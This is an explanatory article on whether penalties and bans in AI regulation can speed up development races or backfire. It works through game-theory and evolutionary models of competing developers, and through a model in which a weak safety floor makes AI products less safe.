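# Can coercive AI regulation provoke races or backfire? Game theory, complex systems and the evidence

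## What coercive regulation, races and backfire mean

Coercive AI regulation restricts AI development or use through penalties or force. A government uses it on companies when it fines a developer for skipping safety tests or bans a type of system. States use it on each other through export controls on advanced chips, economic sanctions and threats. The term excludes voluntary pledges and subsidies for safety research, because a developer can ignore them without being punished.

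People who favour coercive AI rules want to slow or steer a technology that they think could do enormous harm. Many critics accept that aim but argue that penalties and bans change the incentives of developers and states in ways that may speed up an AI race or leave everyone less safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work) until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes an objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a country that stopped alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Companies have used the same reasoning against much smaller rules. *Against racing to AGI*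 (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites OpenAI's warning that rules on copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China.

A race here means a competition in which finishing first is valuable enough that rivals give up safety for speed. This is narrower than ordinary competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no GDP race, for example, because economic growth has no finish line. In AI, the supposed finish line is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else.

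### Coercion at two levels

A government has authority over the companies it regulates. It can inspect them, fine every developer in its territory on the same terms and close a company that refuses to pay. States have no comparable authority over them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) argues that when no authority can make and enforce international law, a policy of restraint may be disastrous for a state that adopts it alone, even if everyone would benefit if all states adopted it.

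A state that wants to restrain a rival therefore has to do the coercing itself. It can withhold chips or, at the extreme, threaten to sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres, a threat that is the basis of a proposed deterrence scheme called mutually assured AI malfunction. The rival may see these measures as a threat to its safety and respond in kind, which is one form of the security dilemma.

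The two levels interact whenever a government restricts its own companies while foreign competitors carry on, because the effect of the domestic rule then depends on another government's decisions.

### Offset, leakage and backfire

Almost any rule with teeth provokes some reaction from the people it binds. Whether the reaction ruins the rule is a question of size.

An offset is a reaction that cancels part of an intervention's effect without reversing it. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) give this example in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*: a household replaces an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year with a more efficient one that should use 10 fewer. Because cooling is now cheaper, the household would use 1 kilowatt-hour more than engineers expected, which cancels a tenth of the saving.

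Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to people or places that the rule does not reach. Suppose a country bans a class of risky training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model), and its developers, who had planned ten, cancel six and move four abroad. Leakage is then 40 per cent. If the four runs are no more dangerous abroad than at home, the leakage offsets only part of the ban's benefit. If each is three times as dangerous abroad, the four together are as dangerous as twelve runs at home, and the ban has made things worse.

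An intervention backfires when it leaves the measure it was meant to improve worse than if there had been no intervention. In the air conditioner example, the household would have to use more than 10 extra kilowatt-hours, raising its consumption above 100. Gillingham and colleagues reviewed the research and found little support for the claim that efficiency gains backfire, although they thought the economy-wide effects were poorly understood.

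The best-known claim that a ban backfired is about driving in Mexico City. In November 1989 the city barred each car from the streets on one weekday, set by the last digit of its licence plate. The police were visible and the fines heavy. Eskeland and Feyzioglu (1997) concluded in *Rationing Can Backfire* that the ban increased total driving. Some households bought another car with a different digit so they could drive every weekday, and then drove more than before.

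Whether a rule has backfired depends on which outcome is measured. A safety rule backfires if it makes AI products less safe, but not if it makes them safer and more expensive.

A rule backfires if it makes the outcome worse than it would have been without the rule, not just worse than it was before. Suppose drivers in a growing city covered 100 million kilometres a month before a driving ban and 105 million a month a year later. If they would have covered 110 million without the ban, it cut driving by 5 million kilometres a month. If they would have covered 102 million, it added 3 million. The before-and-after figures are the same in both cases. Nobody can observe how much people would have driven without the ban, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from similar cities without a ban or from a sharp break in the data on the day the ban began.

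Loose claims about backfire often skip this step. Kreindler (2016) objects that people tend to treat the claim that some drivers buy a second car as if it established that licence-plate bans fail. Kreindler finds even the claim about second cars poorly supported, since Eskeland and Feyzioglu could not reproduce a considerable effect with their own model of car ownership. Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, found no evidence in pollution-monitor readings that the air had improved. That is serious evidence that the ban failed, but it would have backfired on air quality only if the air was dirtier than it would have been without the ban.

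### A race in four outcomes

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how a penalty might help or hurt. Suppose two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose either to develop AI safely or to race. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. If both develop AI safely, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2.

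If Player 2 is safe, Player 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by being safe. If Player 2 races, Player 1 gets 2 by racing and 1 by being safe. Racing is better in both cases. The same is true for Player 2, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both were safe. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation around 1950. Joint racing is its only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains that any payoffs create the dilemma if each player's outcomes rank, from best to worst, as racing alone, joint safety, joint racing and being the only safe player.

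Now let a regulator subtract 2 from the payoff of anyone who races. The table gives Player 1's payoff first in each pair.

| Outcome | No rule | Penalty on both | Penalty on Player 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Player 1 races alone | 4, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Player 2 races alone | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Equilibrium | Both race | Both safe | Player 2 races alone |

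When the penalty applies to both players, safety is the best choice whatever the other does. If the other is safe, a player gets 3 for safety and 2 for racing; if the other races, the payoffs are 1 and 0. Both therefore choose safety, get 3 each and pay no fine. The penalty has to exceed 1, because racing gains a player exactly 1 in this game. With a fine of half a point, both players would still race, and each would end up with 1.5 instead of 2. Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. If inspectors catch only half of all racers, a fine of 4 deters about as well as a certain fine of 2.

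When the penalty applies only to Player 1, that player still chooses safety, because racing now gives it a lower payoff whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 keeps racing and gets 4. Player 1 gets 1, less than the 2 it would get in an unregulated race. The warning about giving China an advantage is based on this reasoning.

Whether this outcome counts as backfire depends on the purpose of the rule. The rule failed if the government wanted to make its own country better off. But it did cut the number of reckless developers in the world from two to one, which may have been the government's aim. The penalty did not make Player 2 race, because Player 2 would have raced anyway.

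Binding both players is routine within one country but very hard between countries. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists the obstacles: no global authority can enforce an agreement, and developers can copy model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and train models in secret.

### When trust or monitoring can replace a penalty

A small change in the payoffs gives a different game, in which each player gets 4 if both are safe. If only one races, the racer gets 3 and the careful player still gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. A player who expects the other to be safe is now better off being safe too. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both players are safe and one where both race, and both players prefer the safe one.

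A player may still race out of fear that the other will, even though both want the same outcome. Let *q* be the chance that the other player chooses safety. Choosing safety then brings 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) on average, and racing brings 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so safety is better when *q* is above one half. A player who thinks its rival is slightly more likely to race than not will therefore race too.

This can be fixed without a penalty by raising *q*, either by building trust or by letting each player watch the other. A player who can see that its rival is being careful gets 4 by staying careful and 3 by racing. It also helps to raise the payoff for being careful while the rival races. If that payoff were 1.5 instead of 1, being careful would be the better choice at any *q* above one third. Jervis makes the same point about states, arguing that a country that can withstand being cheated can wait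 to see what its rival does and need not arm at the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

A one-sided penalty also has a different effect in the assurance game. If it subtracts 2 from Player 1's payoff for racing, Player 1 will certainly choose safety. If Player 2 knows this, it will choose safety too, because it gets 4 for safety and 3 for racing. Both players then get their best outcome, whereas the same penalty left Player 1 with its worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. The penalty doesn't make a careful rival race in either game. A model in which coercion speeds up a race needs something else, such as a choice of how fast to go or a target that treats the penalty as an attack.

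Monitoring can work even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose each player stays safe until it catches the other racing, then races forever. With the payoffs of the first game, a player that cheats gains 1 in the round when it first races and loses 1 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain if the chance of another round is always at least 50 per cent. If discovery takes two rounds instead of one, that chance has to be at least 71 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find the same tendency in a much richer model of two AI firms, where a slower and safer pace is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its progress from its rival.

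### Which game is AI?

Researchers disagree about which game best models AI development, and arguments about regulation depend heavily on the answer. *The Tragedy of Productivity* treats everyone accelerating as the only equilibrium under certain conditions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

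Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs that they attribute to advocates of racing: 3 each for joint restraint, 2 each when both race, and 4 for a side that races alone, which leaves the other with 0. They then argue that joint racing should have a payoff of only 1, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone only 3, because the winner may never gain enough of a lead to dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but it is still weakly dominant. Racing alone now has the same payoff as joint restraint, so a player who races never does worse than one who holds back, and does better if the other side races. This would be a weak prisoner's dilemma under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's classification. Any extra benefit from cooperation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there are several, would make it an assurance game.

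In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the type of game depends partly on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be relative to the prize for winning safely. If the two states are close competitors and consider a catastrophe relatively mild, both race. If they consider it bad enough, both pause. Between these extremes, the result can be an assurance game or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

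The players may prefer the race. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each, while two safe players get 1 each. The players do better by both being safe only if the risk that an unsafe player can accumulate over the whole race exceeds about 13 per cent. Below that level, a fully effective penalty would leave both players worse off, regardless of its effect on bystanders.

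All these payoffs come from argument or assumption, and nobody has measured what winning is worth to a government. The people who draw up the payoff table can also determine the conclusion by leaving out an outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border, which compared three cases in which only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did. It recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

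### What each kind of evidence can show

A model can show that backfire is possible and under what conditions, because the modeller can calculate the outcome with and without the rule. It doesn't show how often those conditions hold in the world. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) wrote in *To regulate or not* that they modelled the AI race because accessible data on it were lacking.

Unlike modellers, experimenters can observe how players actually behave. They can randomly assign some groups to a game with fines and others to the same game without them, then compare the groups to see what difference the fines make. But experimenters also choose the payoffs, and a result from a game with small stakes may not apply to a company with billions invested or a government that fears for its security.

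Observational data, such as chip sales or pollution readings, reflect real stakes and a real rule, but they don't show what would have happened without the rule. Weak substitutes for that comparison can mislead. Gillingham and colleagues warn that studies that only compare people facing different fuel prices tend to find much stronger reactions than studies with better sources of variation. An analyst who made the same mistake with an AI rule could easily report a backfire that never happened.

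## Models of penalties and restraint among competing developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the AI race model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

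A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity", but it measures how much a team loses by not being first, which needn't involve dislike. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level, so the expected gain is *ε* × *e* × safety/*μ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which is an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that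 figure exceeds 1.

With two teams, and *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one half. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2. If there are two teams but coming second is only half as bad, both choose complete safety.

This model has no regulator, but its formula shows how an intervention could help or do harm. Anything that shrinks the winner's advantage makes teams more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams mind losing that money to good causes 40 per cent as much as they would mind a disaster. The effective value of *e* then falls from 1 to 0.625, and safety in the two-team race rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

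Under the same formula, a well-meant rule could also speed up a race. If a government promised an exclusive licence to the first developer to reach some level of capability, the promise would raise *e* and teams would cut safety further, even if the licence came with strict conditions.

### Developers who copy success

Han and colleagues model the race with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever earns more instead of calculating the best choice. Developers from a population of 100 race each other in pairs. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs *c* and moves the developer forward one step, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. Both developers earn some income from products during the race. The first to complete *W* steps wins a prize, *B*, and developers who finish together split it. A developer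 who plays UNSAFE in every round loses everything with probability *p*.

In a short race, the cost of safety and the product income hardly matter because the prize is so much larger. The table shows a developer's average earnings per round, in units of the prize divided by *W*, when risk-takers move 1.5 times as fast as careful developers.

| Developer's situation | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
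|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a careful rival | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes risks, with a careful rival | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Careful, with a risk-taking rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes risks, with a risk-taking rival | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

Two careful developers split the prize and get 0.5 each. Two risk-takers also split it, but they finish *s* = 1.5 times as fast and each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*, so each gets 0.75(1 − *p*). Two careful developers therefore get more than two risk-takers when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 here.

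Imitation doesn't necessarily lead developers to the outcome with the highest payoff for them. A risk-taker who meets a careful rival takes the whole prize and earns 1.5(1 − *p*), while the rival gets nothing. Against an even mix of careful and risk-taking rivals, a careful developer averages 0.25 and a risk-taker averages 1.125(1 − *p*). Being careful therefore gives the higher average only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78.

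When the risk is below 0.33, developers all take risks and earn more than they would if all were careful. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would earn more if all were careful, but imitation leads them to take risks. Above 0.78, careful behaviour spreads without regulation. With five teams racing instead of two, that upper boundary rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include a risk-taker, who then wins.

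The payoffs between the two boundaries describe two different games. At *p* = 0.6 they form a prisoner's dilemma, since taking risks gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Above about 0.67 they form an assurance game. At *p* = 0.7, for example, a risk-taker gets 0.45 against a careful rival, less than the 0.5 it would get by being careful too. Trust or monitoring might then replace a penalty.

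Han and colleagues also include a simple form of regulation, in which an unsafe developer may get caught and lose its product income for that round. In a short race this does not change either boundary, because the income is tiny compared with the prize. A fine on current sales would fail for the same reason if developers believed an enormous prize was close.

Long races work differently because product income matters more than a distant prize. Suppose that safety costs 1 per round, the market is worth 4, and nobody monitors the developers. They would all earn more by taking risks whenever *p* is below 0.5. But once *p* exceeds 0.25, developers who always take risks lose ground to those who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Between those two values, developers are more careful than is best for their own incomes, and closer monitoring can lower their earnings further. Participants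 in the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also responded to their rivals' moves.

### Punishing all risk-taking

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers who act safely and slow down any rival that takes risks, for example by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher somewhat.

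Punishment helps when developers would be better off if everyone were careful. If it is severe enough to bring both developers to a halt, punishers have the advantage over risk-takers at every level of risk between 0.33 and 0.78. But effective punishment that does little harm to the punisher also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is below 0.33. If it made everyone careful at a risk of *p* = 0.2, each developer would earn 0.5 instead of 0.6, a loss of one sixth.

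"Social welfare" in these papers means the average payoff of the developers. Punishing low-risk development backfires on that measure, but it improves safety because fewer developers take risks. No penalty in these results leads developers to take more risks, so the results support a complaint about over-regulation but not the claim that fines speed up races.

Rewards avoid the loss of income when risk is low. Suppose a developer can add 3 to a careful rival's speed by giving up 1.5 of its own. Developers who do this have the advantage over risk-takers once *p* is above 0.44, compared with 0.78 for developers who are careful but don't help. But careful developers who accept help and never give any do better still, so helpers remain rare. When *p* is between 0.33 and 0.78, punishment usually curbs risk-taking at least as well as rewards do. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody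 yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions for products such as new aircraft, whose dangers are clear early on.

### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator who wanted to punish risk-taking only where it does harm would have to know *p* and *s* in advance. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a voluntary agreement that avoids this problem. Before they race, two developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer who declines can take risks without punishment, but one who accepts and then takes risks loses speed. Either the rival who kept the agreement or an outside institution can impose this penalty.

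At low risk, the most successful developers decline agreements and take risks openly. Once the risk rises past 0.33, the most successful are those who keep their agreements, punish anyone who breaks one, and race against anyone who declines to make one. If they didn't race, a developer could decline an agreement and then beat them to the prize. At high risk, safe behaviour spreads with or without agreements. Developers therefore adjust to the level of risk without a regulator having to estimate it.

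The scheme still needs an effective penalty. If punishing a rival slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers will still sign and then cheat. Weaker institutional penalties also do less to make developers careful when they need to be. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares no penalties, penalties for all risk-taking, and penalties only for breach. Both kinds of penalty reduce unsafe development in the range where developers would gain from joint safety, but only penalties for breach do so without discouraging low-risk development.

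### Adding harm to outsiders

All of these conclusions about over-regulation depend on who suffers in a disaster. In the basic model, the only loss is the risk-taker's own earnings. Han and colleagues found that neither boundary in the short race moves when a disaster also hits the rival developer. This is unsurprising, since a careful developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. They didn't model harm to people outside the race.

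To include such harm, let *k* be the loss to outsiders from each disaster, as a multiple of what the risk-taker loses. If we count everyone's losses, joint safety is better when *p* is above (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *k*). With *s* = 1.5, this boundary is 0.33 when *k* = 0, as before. It drops to 0.17 if outsiders lose as much as the developer does, and to 0.03 if they lose nine times as much.

The upper boundary stays at 0.78, because developers still copy whoever earns more and outsiders' losses don't affect developers' earnings. So with *k* = 9, developers take risks that society would want to prevent at every level of *p* from 0.03 to 0.78. A penalty is now needed across most of the range where it had looked harmful. The exemption for developers who decline to make a promise also looks much less attractive, since the people they endanger never agreed to it.

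A fuller account would also include benefits to outsiders. At low risk, two risk-takers earn more than two careful developers only because they reach the same prize sooner. If the prize were a cure for a disease, patients would gain from the speed too, and the boundary would move back up. The model can't show which effect is larger for AI, but people who fear human extinction are in effect assuming that *k* is enormous.

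### Firms that can respond to each other

The developers in these models choose between two speeds. Fudenberg and Koh (September 2026) instead let two profit-seeking firms choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while safety research can handle both firms' AI. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is beyond that level, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing here means that the firms advance together at the speed of safety research.

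In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and the hazard is constant above the safe level. Each unit of a firm's own capability adds 2 to its profit growth, and each unit of its rival's capability subtracts 1. If both firms race rather than pace, each gains an extra half unit of capability per period, which adds a net 0.5 per period to each firm's profit growth.

If the hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the danger, so racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would prefer to pace together, but racing and pacing are both equilibria. Racing can persist because a firm that slowed down alone would lose 1 per period in growth from its own capability, and its rival's progress would hurt it as much as before. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival always races, so endless racing is no longer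 an equilibrium. Pacing still is.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If this research moved at 90 per cent of top speed, the two boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms would gain little by racing ahead of it. Restraint is also harder to start late. If capabilities are far beyond what safety research can handle, the leading firm keeps racing, even when it would have paced itself from a safer starting point.

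Fudenberg and Koh don't model penalties, but their results suggest when one would be needed. At an intermediate hazard, a penalty might have to last only until each firm expects restraint from the other. At a low hazard, it would have to stay in force, because the firms would resume racing as soon as it ended. "Low" here refers only to the danger to the firms' own profits, and society may find the same danger intolerable, as in the evolutionary models. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms took wider losses into account.

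### Secrecy and transparency

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh calculate how much delay firms can tolerate if they see a rival's progress only when it deploys a new model. In the example above, with a discount rate of 3 per period, their formula implies that the delay must be shorter than about 0.09 periods at a hazard of 0.6, and about 0.61 periods at a hazard of 0.9. When the hazard is above 1, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay.

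Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. One can further infer that regulation could lengthen or shorten the delay. A law that punished companies for releasing powerful models, but ignored what they built internally, might encourage them to keep those models hidden longer. If the delay grew past the critical length, firms that had been pacing would start to race, and the law would have backfired. A rule that let inspectors see internal models would shorten the delay and make restraint easier.

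Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect of information. In their two-team race with *μ* and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when nobody knows any team's capability and 67 per cent when everyone knows them all. Teams that learn they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and can't react to a rival that breaks a promise, so information can't help them enforce restraint. Transparency looks more useful if companies have time to respond to each other before the race ends. An inspector could also confirm that every company is keeping to the agreed pace without publishing how close each one is to its rivals.

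### How much of the race comes from competition

Even a company with no rivals would have a reason to hurry, because money is worth more now than later. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate this impatience from the effects of competition. In Gan's model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

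In the main scenario, the three labs spend 50 per cent on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule required all three to spend the same share, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

Gan then asks how much one more month would have to reduce the hazard for a lab to accept the delay. Under the common rule, the month has to cut the total hazard over the race by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for impatience. A lab in the race requires a cut of about 8.3 points. Impatience again accounts for 0.25, and another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 arises because a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of becoming the commercial leader.

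The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk is less clear-cut, because it depends on which cause is removed first. If arriving early no longer improved a lab's chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If each lab first had to take into account all the danger it creates, that alone would cut the chance to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards would provide only 39 per cent of the total improvement. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent. In a version where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the average is 44 per cent.

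Gan didn't measure any of this in real companies. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50 per cent research share is an input. Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until the model's labs chose that share, so the contest accounts for whatever impatience and shared danger leave unexplained. If racing carries less than about a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. Still, the calculation shows that impatience and shared danger alone can't explain why labs would go so fast in a scenario as dangerous as the main one.

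If competition matters this much, a limit on one lab will achieve far less than a limit on all of them. When one lab in the main scenario slows to the pace set by the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, but it would fall about four times as far if the rule bound all three. The rivals slow down here, which is the opposite of a backfire, but their response depends on the size of the prize. With a smaller prize, they would speed up a little if one lab slowed modestly.

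Publishing every research finding immediately would slow the labs as much as the common rule, because no lab could get ahead of the others. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some work private. Publishing findings also differs from letting an inspector check how fast a lab is moving, which gives its rivals nothing they can use.

The model also applies to rules that cover safety but don't limit speed. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan argues that such audits could reduce risk but wouldn't slow the race, even if the law required them.

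Suppose a law forced every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The labs would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, using computing power that had served customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. It would be 4 per cent if the labs kept the same safety share and also faced a common limit on speed.

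In a separate calculation, Gan assumes safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive. This would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept their research share unchanged. But they speed up, which offsets about a quarter of the gain, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

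## A model in which a weak safety rule makes products less safe

A safety rule can make developers less careful when two companies build one product and the rule binds only one of them. The penalties in Han and colleagues' AI races never had this effect. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a general developer that trains a base model and a specialist that adapts it for one field, such as medicine or law. The paper was released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in the journal PNAS in July 2026.

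Laufer explains the idea with an analogy in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* Suppose a law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but put no duties on their suppliers. Suppliers might relax their quality control because they would expect restaurants to check the food.

### Two firms and two floors

The developer moves first and raises the product's safety from zero to some level. The specialist sees that level and can raise it further but can't lower it. Safety in the model is a single number that represents any work that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as filters or extra training against dangerous outputs.

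In the simplest example, each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. Customers pay more for safer products. Total revenue equals the final safety level, and the firms split that revenue equally.

A regulator can set two minimum levels, or floors. One applies to the base model when the developer hands it over, and the other to the specialist's finished product. Laufer and colleagues assume that penalties are strong enough to make every firm comply or leave the market. If either firm leaves, both earn nothing.

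Solving the game starts with the specialist, who moves last. Without rules, adding an amount *x* brings the specialist 0.5*x* in revenue and costs *x*². Revenue minus cost is largest at *x* = 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer can predict this choice. If it invests *d*, it receives half of *d* + 0.25 and pays *d*², so its best choice is also 0.25. Final safety is therefore 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

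The developer wouldn't gain by investing nothing. The specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's half of the revenue would be 0.125.

### How a floor of 0.49 lowers safety

Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the finished product and none for the base model. Products already reach 0.50, but the floor changes what happens if the developer invests nothing. The specialist can no longer stop at 0.25, and has to add the full 0.49 or leave the market. If it complies, it receives 0.245 and spends 0.2401, which leaves a profit of 0.0049, so it stays.

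The developer also receives 0.245 but spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it made before. It therefore cuts its contribution by 0.25. The specialist raises its own by only 0.24, so final safety falls to 0.49.

By the same reasoning, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, while a lower one changes nothing. A developer that invests nothing earns half the floor as long as the specialist stays in the market, and this is more than 0.1875 if the floor is above 0.375. The specialist stays for floors up to 0.50, because half the floor then covers the cost, which is the floor squared. Final safety equals the floor throughout this range, so the damage is greatest just above 0.375, where the product is a quarter less safe than it would have been without the rule.

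The range of floors that backfire widens as the developer's share of revenue grows. It would run from 0.475 to 0.50 if the developer received 10 per cent, and would start at about 0.30 if the developer received 80 per cent.

These figures assume that the firms keep the same split after the regulator announces the rule. In Laufer and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the firms renegotiate the split to maximise their combined earnings. With a floor of 0.49, the developer takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and does half of the safety work, but final safety is still 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games with performance as a second feature of the product, and compared three methods of bargaining over the split. Each method had some combinations of floors that backfired, but these were few and the loss of safety was modest.

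### Why strict floors don't backfire

A floor of 0.50 or more can't make products less safe in this example, because every product on the market has to meet it. Laufer and colleagues call a rule weak if its floor is no higher than the safety level the firms would reach without it. Repealing the floor of 0.49 would fix the problem, but raising it to 0.51 would make products safer than they were before any rule.

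Strict floors have other drawbacks. If the regulator sets a floor of 1 on the specialist alone, final safety doubles to 1. The developer must invest about 0.29, or the specialist would lose money and leave. The developer earns 0.41, more than twice what it made without a rule, while the specialist only breaks even. With a floor above 2, the firms can't cover their costs, so there is no product.

A strict floor can also become weak if the market changes. Suppose a floor of 0.60 has raised safety from 0.50, and customers then become willing to pay 30 per cent more for each unit of safety. The firms would now reach 0.65 without the rule, but with it the developer does better by investing nothing, and safety stays at 0.60. A fixed legal standard that is never updated could therefore hold safety down.

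### Floors on both firms

The regulator can prevent the backfire by also requiring the developer to invest at least 0.25, the amount it would choose without any rules. A lower floor might not be enough. For example, with floors of 0.1 for the base model and 0.45 for the finished product, the developer would cut its investment to 0.1 and final safety would be 0.45.

Higher safety floors can benefit everyone. Suppose the base model has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product 1. Each firm adds 0.5, receives 0.5 in revenue and spends 0.25, leaving a profit of 0.25. Compared with having no rules, final safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third.

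| Floor on base model | Floor on finished product | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a regulator, the firms face a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the revenue, so both add too little. They could each promise to add 0.5, but once the developer had done so, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 by keeping its promise. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than it earns without any agreement. It can foresee this, so it does not add the 0.5.

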